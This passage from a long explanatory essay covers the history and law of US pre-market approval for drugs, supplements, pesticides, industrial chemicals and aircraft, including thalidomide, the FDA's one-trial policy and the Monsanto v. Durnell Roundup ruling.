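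There is less evidence that the disaster got the rest of the Act through. On 1 June 1938, the apple growers still got their clause through the House, even though the Secretary of Agriculture had warned that the old law would be better than a new one containing it. A conference of the two chambers later softened the clause. Cavers's account also shows little public pressure. By his count, the *New York Times* put the bill on its front page once in five years, and consumer groups were still writing to the FDA five months after it passed, asking what had happened to it. Cavers admitted he was a biased judge, and he blamed newspapers for protecting their advertising revenue, but the letters are hard to explain if an outcry had forced Congress to act. Ballentine, writing for the FDA's magazine, says that the deaths "hastened" the law, which may be as much as the record supports.

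Officials also helped shape the lesson people drew from the deaths. Because the law barred the FDA from spending money to lobby Congress, it had already assembled an exhibition of dangerous and useless products it had no power to act against. A journalist named it the "Chamber of Horrors". After the elixir, the FDA's chief, Walter Campbell, publicly called the misbranding charge "technical and trivial" and asked for a law requiring medicines to be safe. Reason's *The Conquering Bureaucracy*, a review of Carpenter's later history of the agency, describes FDA officials' long record of exploiting such opportunities to gain influence.

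Huber's account explains why the approval section applied only to new drugs. The companies behind Listerine and Vick's remedies had allies in the Senate who fought the seizure rules because those rules threatened products already on the shelves. The approval section burdened only products that did not yet exist, and it passed the Senate without debate.

### Thalidomide

Senator Estes Kefauver began the hearings that led to the 1962 law because he thought drugs cost too much. His bill would have made companies license their patents to competitors after three years for a royalty of about 8%. It also required proof that new drugs worked. The bill had stalled when news of thalidomide reached the American public.

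A West German company introduced thalidomide as a sedative in 1957, and doctors in 46 countries prescribed it, often for morning sickness. It damaged the fetus, and thousands of children were born with shortened limbs. An American company applied to sell it in the United States in 1960. The FDA's reviewer, Frances Kelsey, worried about reports of nerve damage in adults and asked for more evidence. Under the 1938 law, she had to keep finding the application incomplete, or it would have taken effect after 60 days. The application was still pending when doctors abroad discovered that the drug caused birth defects.

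*History of Federal Regulation* attributes the United States' escape from thalidomide to bureaucratic delay, on the grounds that nobody at the FDA had suspected birth defects. But Kelsey was asking the company to show that the drug was safe, and a reviewer who does that doesn't have to predict which harm will appear. The episode is weaker evidence for approval in itself, because Canada also reviewed new drugs before sale and allowed thalidomide.

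Congress dropped the patent rules from Kefauver's bill and passed the rest in October 1962. From then on, in the words of *New Rules for New Drugs*, the FDA "had affirmatively to say yes", and makers had to prove that a drug worked. Econlib's *Two Thalidomide Disasters* argues that this was an odd response, since thalidomide was an effective sedative and the FDA could already reject unsafe drugs. The objection is right about the proof of effectiveness, which came from Kefauver's campaign, not the disaster. But it overlooks that the law also gave the FDA control over human trials. The 1938 Act had allowed the American company to give thalidomide to more than a thousand doctors to try on patients, and some American babies were harmed as a result.

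### What a maker has to show

A company that wants to test a new drug on people first sends the FDA its laboratory and animal results. It can begin trials 30 days later unless the agency objects, but it cannot sell the drug until the agency approves it. Phase 1 usually gives the drug to between 20 and 100 people to look for side effects and a tolerable dose. Phase 2 tests it on up to several hundred patients. Phase 3 typically compares it with a placebo or an existing treatment in several hundred to a few thousand patients.

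The law requires "substantial evidence" of effectiveness from "adequate and well-controlled investigations". These investigations are meant to separate the drug's effect from placebo effects, biased observation and changes that would have happened anyway, according to FDA's *Demonstrating Substantial Evidence of Effectiveness for Human Drug and Biological Products* (2026). Companies therefore assign patients to treatments at random and, where they can, keep both patients and doctors from knowing who got which treatment. To be approved, a drug must also be safe. All drugs have side effects, so the FDA counts a drug as safe if its benefits outweigh its risks for the use on the label.

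Even a trial with 3,000 patients can miss a rare harm. If a drug kills one patient in 10,000, there is about a 74% chance that none of the 3,000 will die from it. Companies therefore have to report harms after approval, and the FDA can require further studies, order stronger warnings or withdraw the drug.

Companies would have little reason to run most of these trials without the FDA's veto. Trials are expensive, may show that a drug doesn't work, and produce information that competitors can use. The AI Now Institute's *Lessons from the FDA for AI* (2024) argues that producing this information is as valuable as keeping unsafe drugs off the market. It adds that the FDA's power drops sharply once a drug is on sale, because the company no longer needs anything from the agency.

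The veto also produced information about old drugs. After 1962 the FDA asked the National Academy of Sciences to help review the drugs it had let through since 1938 on evidence of safety alone. By 1984 the agency had dealt with 3,443 products and found 1,051 of them ineffective, including many that doctors had been prescribing for decades.

### The cost of waiting

The economist Sam Peltzman published the best-known criticism of the 1962 law in 1973. He estimated from earlier years how many new drugs would have appeared without the law, and found that fewer than half that many did. He also looked for a benefit. If the old system had let through many useless drugs, doctors should have tried them and given them up, so sales of new drugs should have held up better after 1962, but they did not. Peltzman concluded that the law cost patients about as much as a 5 to 10% tax on their medicines.

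Part of the decline had other causes. The number of new drugs had already been falling since about 1959. In 1978, Henry Grabowski, John Vernon and Lacy Glenn Thomas published a comparison of the United States and Britain. They found that during the 1960s the number of new drugs per dollar of research fell about sixfold in the United States and about threefold in Britain, which did not yet require proof of effectiveness. This suggests that the American law roughly doubled the cost of a new drug. The effect may have been larger, because Britain introduced its own safety reviews during the same period.

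Peltzman's finding about benefits has held up less well. It relies on doctors noticing when a drug does not work, which is hard when many patients recover anyway. The 1,051 ineffective products suggest that doctors often did not notice.

Delaying a good drug causes deaths as well as financial losses. *History of Federal Regulation* says that by the end of the 1970s, patients were waiting more than a decade for new life-saving drugs. AIDS patients in the 1980s were an exception to Huber's point that people don't know what they are missing. They knew which drugs were in trials and that they would die before the trials ended, and they organised. The FDA responded with faster routes to approval, including one that accepts a surrogate endpoint, such as a blood count, in place of longer survival.

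In exchange for the 1992 fees, the FDA accepted deadlines, originally 12 months for a standard review and six for a priority one. Harvard Magazine's *Prescription for Error?* (2008) reports that Carpenter blames this arrangement for flaws in the review system. With two colleagues, he found that drugs approved in the last two months before a deadline were more likely than others to have serious safety problems later. The FDA disputed the data. If the finding is right, some of the review time that critics consider wasted was preventing harm, though the finding doesn't show whether faster reviews saved more people than they hurt.

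### One trial or two

For decades the FDA normally expected two successful trials. In 1997 Congress allowed it to accept one trial with "confirmatory evidence", such as results from a related disease. In February 2026 the agency's commissioner, Martin Makary, and its head of vaccines and biological products, Vinay Prasad, announced that one trial would become the default. Their article, *One Pivotal Trial, the New Default Option for FDA Approval* (2026), puts the cost of a late-stage trial at $30 million to $150 million.

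Prasad and Makary also give the statistical case for the old two-trial rule. At the usual threshold, a worthless drug has a 2.5% chance of passing one trial by luck, and a chance of 2.5% of 2.5%, or about 6 in 10,000, of passing two. But they argue that companies no longer test substances at random and know far more about how a drug works in the body before starting trials. They add that a badly designed trial misleads even when repeated.

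The case for requiring a second trial depends on how many of the drugs that reach this stage work. Suppose companies test 10,000 drugs, of which 1,000 work, and a trial passes 90% of working drugs and 2.5% of useless ones. If the FDA requires one trial and ignores all other evidence, it approves 900 working drugs and 225 useless ones, so a fifth of approved drugs are useless. If it requires two, it approves 810 working drugs and about six useless ones. The second trial keeps out about 219 useless drugs but also 90 working ones. But if half of the drugs tested work, fewer than 3% of those that pass a single trial are useless, and the second trial is much harder to justify.

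The FDA accepts this reasoning in its draft guidance of June 2026, according to Arnold & Porter's *FDA Issues Revised Draft Guidance on Demonstrating Substantial Evidence of Effectiveness* (2026). The agency warns that the usual threshold may be too lenient for a single trial of a drug that seemed unlikely to work, and says that a looser one may be enough for a drug with strong supporting evidence. The law firm thinks the change could require the FDA to justify demanding a second trial. That would shift some of the burden of proof from the maker back to the agency without a change in the statute.

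In practice, the FDA had already moved a long way toward relying on single studies. Kaplan (2026), in *Changes in evidence used for FDA Novel Drug Approvals*, reviewed the new drugs approved from 2016 to 2024 and found that from 2017 the most common number of supporting studies was one. Prasad and Makary say a formal default still matters because people tend to stick with defaults.

The future of the FDA's one-trial policy is uncertain. Former FDA officials criticised how the agency made and announced it (Al-Faruque, 2026, *Experts react to FDA’s shift to single pivotal trials for most drugs*). Makary resigned in the spring, and in July the acting commissioner told Congress that some of Makary's other journal articles were not FDA policy. The one-trial article was not among those named in *Diamantas backtracks on Makary’s policies issued in journal articles* (Al-Faruque, 2026). Sara Brenner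 took over as acting commissioner at the start of December (Gardner, 2026, *Sara Brenner again tapped to lead FDA as ‘acting’ commissioner*). The public had until 22 September to comment on the draft, which does not bind the agency or companies. That month, the leaders of the European Medicines Agency argued against making one trial a "rigid, default position" (Clinical Supply Leader, 2026, *The "Super-Pivotal" Trial And Clinical Supply*). The European agency has accepted single trials since 2001, but only if the results are exceptionally strong.

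### Lawsuits after approval

*Wyeth v. Levine* (2009) arose after Diana Levine, a Vermont musician, lost her forearm to gangrene. A clinic had injected her with an anti-nausea drug, and some of it reached an artery. The FDA had approved the drug's label, which warned of this danger but did not rule out the method of injection. A jury found the warning inadequate. Wyeth, the manufacturer, argued that it could not obey both the jury and the FDA.

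The Supreme Court disagreed, 6 to 3. FDA rules let a company strengthen a warning without waiting for permission, and Wyeth had no clear evidence that the agency would have rejected a stronger one. The majority also thought that lawsuits uncover risks the FDA misses, since the maker knows more about its drug than the agency, especially after sales begin.

A year earlier, the Supreme Court had reached the opposite result for medical devices. *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008) concerned a balloon catheter that burst in Charles Riegel's artery while a surgeon was inflating it beyond its rated pressure. Congress had introduced device approval in 1976, after the Dalkon Shield contraceptive injured many women, and had barred states from imposing requirements "different from, or in addition to" the federal ones. The Court held 8–1 that a jury's negligence verdict would be such a requirement.

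That protection covers only the riskiest devices, which go through full approval. Most others reach the market after a much shorter review of whether they resemble an existing product, and patients can still sue the makers over the design. Patients can also sue the maker of a fully approved device for breaking FDA rules.

The difference between the two cases comes mostly from the wording of the statutes, not from a decision that patients need lawsuits more for pills than for catheters. The 1938 drug law had no clause overriding state lawsuits. The 1976 device law did, because California had set up its own approval scheme for devices and Congress did not want manufacturers to face a different one in every state. The results can be arbitrary even among drugs. In *PLIVA v. Mensing* (2011), the Court blocked similar claims against makers of generic drugs because they have to copy the brand-name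 label and cannot strengthen it themselves. Two patients hurt by the same chemical may therefore have different rights, depending on whether the pharmacist gave them the brand-name or the generic version.

### Dietary supplements

The FDA also regulates vitamins, herbal extracts and other dietary supplements, but their makers do not need its approval. The agency once tried to control supplements as food additives, which have needed approval since 1958. Makers and users responded with a huge letter-writing campaign, and in 1994 Congress took that power away in the Dietary Supplement Health and Education Act. Huber's theory would predict this for a product that millions of people already used, because they knew what they stood to lose.

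Under the 1994 Act, a company can sell any ingredient that was on the market before October of that year without submitting evidence. For most newer ingredients, it has to notify the FDA 75 days before selling. The company may claim on the label that a product supports a function of the body if it adds that the FDA has not evaluated the claim, but it may not claim that the product treats a disease. To remove a supplement as unsafe, the FDA has to prove that the supplement presents a "significant or unreasonable risk".

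The FDA, for example, took nine years to secure a ban on ephedra, a herbal stimulant sold for weight loss. It proposed limits in 1997 after reports of heart attacks, strokes and deaths. One leading seller had received thousands of customer complaints, but the law did not then require it to report them to the FDA. The agency banned ephedra in 2004. A manufacturer sued, and a federal judge ruled in 2005 that the FDA had not proved that low doses were dangerous. An appeals court restored the ban in 2006.

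## Pesticides and industrial chemicals

Ethylene oxide is a gas that can cause cancer. Companies use it to sterilise medical equipment, and because it kills microbes, American law treats it as a pesticide for that purpose. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) must approve a pesticide before anyone may sell it. Factories use far more ethylene oxide to make antifreeze and plastics. For those uses it counts as an industrial chemical, and its makers have never needed permission to sell it.

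Congress regulated pesticides and industrial chemicals at different times and for different reasons. It began with pesticides in 1910, to stop sellers from cheating farmers.

### From fraud to health

Early in the twentieth century, farmers sprayed their crops with arsenic compounds such as Paris green and lead arsenate. A farmer couldn't see whether a powder was full strength, and might find out only after insects had eaten the crop. The Insecticide Act of 1910 therefore banned adulterated and mislabelled products, as the Pure Food and Drug Act of 1906 had done for drugs. Paris green had to contain at least 50% arsenious oxide. The 1910 Act also limited how much of the arsenic could dissolve in water, because dissolved arsenic burns leaves. It set no limit to protect the workers who sprayed it or the people who ate the fruit.

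In 1947, as the use of DDT and other synthetic pesticides was spreading, Congress replaced that Act with the Federal Insecticide, Fungicide, and Rodenticide Act (FIFRA). Makers had to register each product with the Department of Agriculture before selling it across state lines. The most toxic products had to carry a skull and crossbones, and makers had to colour certain white powders so that nobody would mistake them for flour.

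But the Secretary of Agriculture could not refuse to register a product, as the U.S. Supreme Court explained in *Monsanto Co. v. Durnell* (2026), a case about the weedkiller Roundup. If officials objected, the maker could insist on registration "under protest" and start selling. The government then had to prove in court that the product broke the law, as it had under the 1910 Act.

Congress ended sale under protest in 1964, two years after Rachel Carson's book *Silent Spring* drew public attention to the harm pesticides did to wildlife. Officials could now refuse or cancel a registration, and the maker had to show its product complied. This turned registration into pre-market approval. The new rules also covered pesticides already on sale, whereas the 1938 drug law had applied only to new drugs.

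The legal test still concerned the label. A product was misbranded if people could follow its label and still injure humans, other vertebrates or vegetation. This wording covered neighbours and wildlife as well as a farmer's family, livestock and crops. A product that no directions could make safe was therefore unlawful whatever its label said. The EPA took over pesticide regulation in 1970 and cancelled nearly all uses of DDT in June 1972 because of its dangers, including harm to fish and birds.

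Four months later, Congress wrote this wider aim into FIFRA. Before registering a pesticide, the EPA must now conclude that the product will not generally cause "unreasonable adverse effects" on health or the environment, taking into account its economic and social benefits. In 1978 Congress allowed the agency to register pesticides without checking whether they work, and a year later the EPA largely stopped checking. Pesticide law had lost most of its original purpose but kept the procedures that grew out of it. Drug law, by contrast, came to require proof of effectiveness as well as safety.

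Older pesticides faced weaker controls in practice. The 1972 law gave the EPA four years to review them against the new standard, but the agency did not finish until 2008, and most of them stayed on sale during the review. Makers withdrew many others because they did not want to pay for the tests.

### The Toxic Substances Control Act

Nobody had a register of industrial chemicals when Congress passed the Toxic Substances Control Act in 1976, so the EPA had to ask companies what they were making. They reported about 62,000 substances, and the Act let nearly all of them stay on the market without review. The main exception was PCBs, a group of long-lasting insulating fluids, which Congress itself ordered off the market.

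The Act required companies to notify the EPA 90 days before they started producing a new chemical. They had to hand over any safety data they had but did not have to run any tests. Congress's auditors, the Government Accountability Office, reported in 2005 that only about 15% of notices included health or safety test data. The EPA's scientists mostly had to estimate a chemical's toxicity from its resemblance to better-known ones.

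The EPA could order tests, but it usually had to show first that the chemical might present an unreasonable risk, which is hard to do without tests. It also had to write a formal regulation each time. By 2005 it had required testing of fewer than 200 of the original 62,000 chemicals. The law also discouraged companies from testing voluntarily, because the results could only give the EPA grounds to act against them.

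Restricting an existing chemical was harder still. The EPA had to prove that the risk was unreasonable and choose the "least burdensome" way of reducing it. It started work on asbestos in 1979 and banned most uses in 1989. In *Corrosion Proof Fittings v. EPA* (1991), a federal appeals court threw out most of the ban. The agency had compared a ban with doing nothing but had not fully evaluated milder options, such as warning labels. The judges also thought some parts of the ban were far too expensive for the lives they would save, and noted that swallowed toothpicks would kill more than twice as many people as the ban on asbestos pipes, shingles and roof coatings would save.

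The EPA did not ban another existing chemical under this power until after Congress changed the law. Other rules did limit asbestos in workplaces and in the air, so lawsuits were not the only control on it. But Shavell gave asbestos as an example of a danger that the law regulates for good reason, and the case is awkward for his argument because the statute written for that purpose could not deliver strict control.

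### The 2016 amendment and REACH

In 2016 Congress amended the Toxic Substances Control Act with support from both parties. The EPA must now reach a decision on a new chemical's risk before a company can start making it. Previously, a company could start once 90 days had passed, even if the EPA had made no decision. If the EPA has too little information, it must restrict the chemical or hold it back until the company supplies more. New industrial chemicals therefore need something very close to pre-market approval.

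Existing chemicals stay on sale, and the EPA still has to show they are dangerous. But it must now review them on a schedule, and it can order tests without writing a regulation. It considers costs only when choosing a remedy, not when judging whether a risk is unreasonable. Congress also deleted the "least burdensome" requirement. In March 2024 the EPA banned the only type of asbestos American companies still imported, 45 years after its first attempt began.

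The EPA must have at least 20 reviews of high-priority chemicals under way at any time, and each may take about three years. At that minimum pace, reviewing the roughly 40,000 listed chemicals still in commercial use would take about 6,000 years. Many are probably harmless enough not to need a full review, but someone has to examine them to determine which.

The European Union's REACH regulation, in force since 2007, covers old chemicals as well as new ones. A company that makes or imports a tonne or more of a substance a year must register it with the European Chemicals Agency and supply safety data, and the required tests increase with the tonnage. Without the data, the company may not sell the chemical. Companies had until 2018 to register the last of the existing substances.

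When a company registers a chemical under REACH, the agency checks that the file is complete but does not approve the chemical. The company can normally go ahead after three weeks. Officials examine only a sample of files in depth, originally at least 5% and now at least 20%, so bad data can go unnoticed. To restrict an ordinary chemical, European authorities must still show that it poses an unacceptable risk. For listed substances of very high concern, such as some carcinogens, the burden of proof is on companies. They must stop using these substances by a set date unless they get permission by showing either that they can control the risk, or that the benefits outweigh it and no suitable alternative exists.

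| Substances | What happens before sale | Who must prove what |
|---|---|---|
| American pesticides, since 1972 | The EPA approves the product and its label | The maker must show that the product will not cause unreasonable harm |
| New American industrial chemicals, 1976–2016 | The maker notifies the EPA and waits 90 days | The EPA must find grounds to object, often without test data |
| New American industrial chemicals, since 2016 | The maker waits for the EPA's decision | The EPA must make a finding, but can hold the chemical back for lack of evidence |
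| Existing American industrial chemicals | Nothing | The EPA must prove an unreasonable risk |
| Most chemicals under REACH | The maker registers the chemical with safety data | The maker supplies the data; authorities must show an unacceptable risk |
| Listed substances under REACH | The company needs permission to keep using them | The company must justify the use |

### Why the law treated them differently

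Toxicity alone does not seem to explain why pesticides need approval before sale, though it seems natural to make the maker of a product designed to kill insects prove that it will not harm people. Arsenic sprays were just as poisonous in 1910, but Congress was worried about their strength then, and it did not let officials refuse a pesticide until 1964. Ethylene oxide is also equally toxic in a steriliser and in an antifreeze plant, yet the law treats the two uses differently.

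The number of chemicals matters more. Pesticides contain roughly a thousand active ingredients, while the first list of industrial chemicals had 62,000. Testing each of those at the $20 million in Huber's pesticide example would have cost $1.24 trillion. That is a good reason not to have required full testing of every chemical, but a weaker reason to have required none. European companies have registered more than 20,000 substances under REACH, which kept the cost down by requiring fewer tests for chemicals made in small amounts. The size of the backlog also doesn't explain why Congress required so little evidence about new chemicals, since only about 700 a year were entering the market.

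The structure of the two industries helps explain why pesticides had a register. A farmer buying lead arsenate had no laboratory to test it, whereas a paint company could analyse a solvent and change supplier if it was impure. Farmers wanted protection from fraudulent sellers, and honest makers wanted those sellers out of the market. By 1947 makers also preferred a single federal system to differing state rules. Industrial chemicals mostly hurt workers and neighbours, who had no contract with the maker and often did not know what they were breathing.

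Large pesticide makers may also have come to accept registration because it kept out smaller competitors, as Stigler's theory of capture suggests. In a separate opinion in *Durnell*, Justice Clarence Thomas argues that the required studies keep out any firm that is not a "worldwide chemical conglomerate" like Monsanto's owner. But Dow, DuPont and Monsanto also made industrial chemicals, and the industry fought approval requirements for those.

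Timing seems to explain most of the remaining difference. Huber's distinction between old and new risks fits the 1976 Act closely, because Congress set up weak screening for new chemicals and left established ones alone. Pesticides fit less well, because the 1964 law applied to established products. But by then their makers had been filing papers with the government for 17 years. Letting officials reject products they already had on file was a much smaller step than creating an approval system for 62,000 chemicals.

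### Proving that a chemical caused a cancer

People may still sue if an approved product turns out to be harmful, but when the harm is cancer, it is hard to prove that the product caused a particular case. Suppose 2% of people develop a certain cancer during their lives, which is about the American figure for non-Hodgkin lymphoma, a cancer of the immune system, and that years of using a weedkiller raise the risk to 2.8%. Among 10,000 long-term users, 280 would get the cancer. About 200 of them would have got it anyway, and the weedkiller would have caused the other 80 cases. The tumours look the same, so doctors cannot tell which patients got cancer because of the weedkiller.

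In a civil case, the plaintiff normally has to prove that the product more likely than not caused their illness. For any one of these 280 people, the chance that it did is 80 in 280, or 29%. If courts went by these figures alone, all 280 would lose, and the maker would pay nothing for the 80 cancers it caused. Strict liability would not help them, because they would still have to prove the cause.

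If the weedkiller instead raises the risk to 4.2%, 420 users fall ill, and the chance that it caused any one case is 220 in 420, or 52%. All 420 would win, including the 200 whom the product did not harm. With damages of $1 million each, the maker would pay $420 million for $220 million of harm, whereas in the first example it would pay nothing for $80 million of harm.

All this assumes somebody knows how much the weedkiller raises the risk. Imagine a study that follows 10,000 users and 10,000 non-users for ten years, during which 0.2% of the non-users develop the cancer. With the smaller increase in risk, researchers would expect 20 cases among non-users and 28 among users. But even if the weedkiller were harmless, users would have at least eight more cases than non-users about 12% of the time by chance. A study ten times as large would give a clear answer, if researchers could find that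 many users and work out how much each had sprayed, perhaps decades earlier.

Juries hear experts disagree about the studies and about what else might have made the plaintiff ill. They don't settle these disagreements by formula, and they can reach very different verdicts on similar evidence. The lawsuits over Roundup show how much can depend on the jury's judgment.

### Glyphosate

Monsanto introduced Roundup in 1974, and its active ingredient, glyphosate, became the most widely used herbicide in the world. The EPA has said since 1991 that glyphosate is unlikely to cause cancer in people, and regulators in Canada, Australia, Japan and the European Union agree. In 2015, however, the World Health Organization's cancer research agency classified it as "probably carcinogenic". The agencies disagree partly because the cancer agency assesses whether a substance can cause cancer at all, while the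 EPA considers the doses people are likely to receive. Scientists also interpret the same studies differently.

About 200,000 claims followed, according to Lieb's *Court approves $7.25 billion settlement with Bayer* (2026). Only a couple of dozen reached a jury. Some juries found for Monsanto, which the German company Bayer bought in 2018, and one in Georgia awarded $2.1 billion. By the summer of 2026, Monsanto had settled more than 100,000 claims for about $11 billion, or at most about $110,000 per claim on average, according to The Regulatory Review's *EPA-Approved Pesticide Labels Reign Supreme*.

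These lawsuits were possible largely because of *Bates v. Dow Agrosciences* (2005), in which a group of Texas peanut farmers said that Dow's new weedkiller, Strongarm, had damaged their crops. The label recommended Strongarm wherever peanuts grow, but it stunted the plants in alkaline soil, which is common in west Texas. Under the 1979 waiver, the EPA had approved the label without checking whether the product worked. The pesticide law was originally meant to protect farmers from bad pesticides, but these farmers could only turn to the courts.

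Dow relied on FIFRA's preemption clause, which bars states from imposing labelling requirements "in addition to or different from" the federal ones. The Supreme Court held that the clause did not affect claims that a pesticide was badly designed or made, that its maker had tested it carelessly, or that it broke an express promise, because none of these requires a particular label. A claim over a missing warning does impose a labelling requirement, but the Court said it could still go ahead if state law required no more than FIFRA's own ban on misbranding, which covers labels that omit a necessary warning. It sent the case back for the lower courts to compare the state and federal requirements.

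For the next two decades, nearly every court that considered the question let Roundup users sue over the lack of a cancer warning. One of those users, John Durnell, had used Roundup for about 20 years when he developed non-Hodgkin lymphoma. He sued Monsanto in Missouri in 2019, and a jury awarded him $1.25 million for the company's failure to warn.

### Monsanto v. Durnell

On 25 June 2026 the Supreme Court ruled against Durnell by 7 votes to 2. Justice Brett Kavanaugh wrote for the majority that the EPA cannot register a pesticide without deciding that its label contains every necessary warning. Once the EPA approves the label, the manufacturer must use it and may not add a cancer warning without the agency's permission. Kavanaugh concluded that the approved label is therefore a federal requirement, and that a jury that punishes Monsanto for leaving out a cancer warning is imposing a different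 one, which the preemption clause forbids.

The majority relied heavily on *Riegel*, the medical-device case, because the clause in the device law is almost identical. It distinguished *Bates*, reasoning that the EPA had never reviewed whether Strongarm worked but had repeatedly reviewed whether glyphosate causes cancer.

Justice Ketanji Brown Jackson, joined by Justice Neil Gorsuch, thought the majority had mistaken the EPA's opinion for the law. Under FIFRA, registration may not "be construed as a defense for the commission of any offense" under the Act, and is only initial evidence that a label complies. A pesticide with an approved label can therefore still be misbranded, and a state that penalises the same omission imposes no requirement beyond federal law. Jackson also pointed out that if approval settled the matter, the Court would have had no reason to send *Bates* back to the lower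 court.

The majority replied that the clause about defences concerns only the EPA's own enforcement, and called it a "vestige" of the 1947 Act, when the government had to register everything and registration proved nothing. The history supports this account of the clause's origin. But Congress kept the clause when it rewrote the Act in 1972, after registration had become much more significant.

The majority and the dissent also disagreed about whether the EPA would ever penalise a company for using an approved label. The majority thought it highly doubtful, and government lawyers had told the Court that the agency doesn't do this. Jackson found that it had done so to Monsanto. In 1999 the EPA approved a Roundup label with no warning that the product could leak, then fined the company for misbranding because it could leak onto people who followed the directions. The dissent also lists at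 least six occasions on which the EPA let makers, including a Bayer subsidiary, add a cancer warning for particular states without prior approval.

Durnell had warned that new evidence might emerge long after the EPA approves a label. The majority answered that makers must report new evidence of harm, that the agency must review each pesticide every 15 years, and that anyone can petition it to act. Glyphosate's history makes these safeguards less reassuring. A federal appeals court set aside the EPA's latest review decision in 2022, and the agency does not expect to finish an updated assessment until early 2027 (Neeley, 2026, *EPA, HHS partner on glyphosate study*). In November 2026, researchers at the National Institutes of Health released three preliminary analyses linking glyphosate to cancer, according to *Three New NIH Studies Link Glyphosate to Cancer* (2026), a press release from the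 Center for Biological Diversity, which campaigns against the chemical.

Commentators disagree about how far the ruling reaches. Hjelmaas, in *SCOTUS Rules FIFRA Preempts State Failure-to-Warn Claims for Roundup Cancer Warnings*, expects other regulated industries to use it, while The Regulatory Review describes it as a narrow reading of one provision. The majority noted that several other federal laws contain similar clauses, so Hjelmaas is probably right about products covered by those laws. But this doesn't mean that federal approval blocks lawsuits where Congress wrote no such clause, as with brand-name drugs.

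### What is left of the lawsuits

People who blame Roundup for their cancer can still sue on grounds that don't depend on the label, such as defective design, but these claims are harder to win. In October 2026 a St. Louis jury rejected three women's claims of defective design, negligence and fraud (Claims Journal, *Bayer Wins Roundup Trial as Settlement Decision Looms*, 2026). Earlier awards are also in doubt. That month the Supreme Court told the lower court to reconsider a $28 million award to a Californian man (Law360, *High Court Sends Back $28M Roundup Verdict After Durnell*).

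States also keep the power to restrict or ban pesticides. Missouri could therefore ban the sale of Roundup, but its courts cannot hold Monsanto liable for failing to print a warning on the bottle.

Bayer had proposed a nationwide settlement in February 2026, before the ruling. It would pay up to $7.25 billion over as long as 21 years to Roundup users who have non-Hodgkin lymphoma or develop it later. The ruling made the offer more attractive. In August, officials were still processing requests from people who had opted out and wanted to rejoin, according to Bayer's *Roundup™ Litigation* page.

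A Missouri judge approved the settlement on 20 November. Average payments range from $10,000 for people diagnosed at 78 or older to $165,000 for farm and other workers with long exposure who developed an aggressive cancer before 60. The lawyers receive $600 million. The judge saw a risk that Bayer would file for bankruptcy if the court rejected the deal, so even one of the world's largest chemical companies might have become judgment-proof.

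The approval of the Missouri Roundup deal can be appealed. In the spring, a federal judge in San Francisco who oversees thousands of other Roundup cases had "grave concerns" about whether a Missouri court could bind people in other states who do not yet have cancer, according to Bloomberg Law's *Federal Judge Has ‘Grave Concerns’ About Missouri Roundup Deal* (2026). One lawyer who opposed the deal complained that it restricts future patients' legal options for decades while the product stays on the market.

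Many of the claims came from people who had used Roundup on their lawns and gardens, and Lieb reports that the lawsuits led Bayer to remove glyphosate from its new American products for home use. Farmers still use it. If glyphosate causes cancer, the lawsuits protected gardeners from a danger that the EPA had missed. If it does not, they removed a safe product from garden centres and cost Bayer billions of dollars, which is the kind of mistake that Schwartzstein and Shleifer want a regulator's approval to prevent.

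According to *Roundup Settlement Gains Court Approval* (Martin, 2026), the settlement covers only people exposed to Roundup before 17 February 2026. Anyone who first used it after that date gets none of the money and, since *Durnell*, cannot sue over the missing warning.

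## Cars and aircraft

Cars and aeroplanes reached the public within a generation of each other, but American law treats them differently. The government must approve the design of a new airliner before an airline can carry passengers in it, whereas a carmaker can sell a new model without any official having checked that it is safe.

Huber observed that Congress sets standards for cars but screens aircraft, and he would attribute the difference to timing. Congress regulated aircraft in 1926, when the country had perhaps a couple of thousand, and car design in 1966, when Americans owned nearly 80 million cars.

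### Why the aircraft industry wanted regulation

In 1922 Americans operated about 1,200 civilian aeroplanes. Established companies ran half of them and had 12 accidents, which injured seven people. Travelling "gypsy" pilots, who bought obsolete military planes for a few hundred dollars and sold rides, had 122 accidents, which injured 100. TIME took these figures from a trade body for the aircraft industry, which had an interest in making the travelling pilots look dangerous. But the gap is large, and Shavell's reasoning would predict one, because a company with repair shops and a reputation had something to lose in a lawsuit, while a travelling pilot might own little besides the plane.

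Insurers could not tell good pilots from bad ones, because pilots exaggerated their flying hours and left out their accidents. In 1920 an association of insurers turned to Underwriters' Laboratories (UL), a private testing company. By 1925 UL had registered 47 pilots and 44 planes but had certified only 11 planes as airworthy, according to UL's *Safety Takes Flight*. The scheme was voluntary, like the Manchester boiler association, so the people who most needed inspection could avoid it.

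Manufacturers and airlines therefore asked for federal rules. More than fifty executives and pilots petitioned the President in 1921 (Johnson 2011, *Taking Off*). Manufacturers hoped that official certificates would remove unsafe designs from the market and increase public trust in the rest. Airlines feared that each state would write its own rules. Herbert Hoover, then Secretary of Commerce, called aviation "the only industry that favors having itself regulated by the federal government."

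Huber's theory does not easily explain why the aircraft makers wanted an approval requirement. Stigler's theory fits better, since the burden would fall mostly on itinerant "gypsy" pilots. But the established firms also wanted to win over frightened passengers, who had reason to worry. Of the first 40 pilots the Post Office hired to fly the mail, only eight were alive eight years later.

Congress still took five years to act, partly because some members wanted to leave aviation to the states. In 1925 it moved airmail to private contractors, which made some federal supervision hard to avoid. That September a naval airship, the *Shenandoah*, crashed in a storm. General Billy Mitchell publicly blamed the government's neglect of aviation, and President Coolidge appointed a board to investigate. Downs, in *Calvin Coolidge, Dwight Morrow, and the Air Commerce Act of 1926*, credits the board's report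 with breaking the deadlock. The crash may help explain the law's timing but not its form, because a civil airworthiness certificate would not have protected a naval airship.

### Type certification

The *Air Commerce Act of 1926* regulated flying rather than sales, so a maker could sell an uncertified plane, but anyone who flew it between states faced a $500 penalty. The Secretary of Commerce could demand full details of the design, the calculations behind it and the materials. The government issued Aircraft Type Certificate No. 1 to the Buhl Airster, an open three-seat biplane, according to *William P. MacCracken, Jr*, a history by the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the current regulator.

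A new airliner needs a type certificate for its design. To get one, the maker first agrees with the FAA on which rules apply, then submits drawings and calculations, loads parts of the structure until they break, and flies prototypes. The FAA also approves the factory's quality control and issues an airworthiness certificate for each plane.

The maker also has to work out what would happen if each system failed. A failure that could destroy the plane should happen no more than about once in a billion hours of flight, and the design must not let any single fault cause it. A fleet of 1,000 airliners, each flying 3,000 hours a year, would need more than 300 years to fly a billion hours. Since no test programme could last that long, the maker calculates the risk from the failure rates of parts and from assumptions about how pilots will react.

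### Delegation and the 737 MAX

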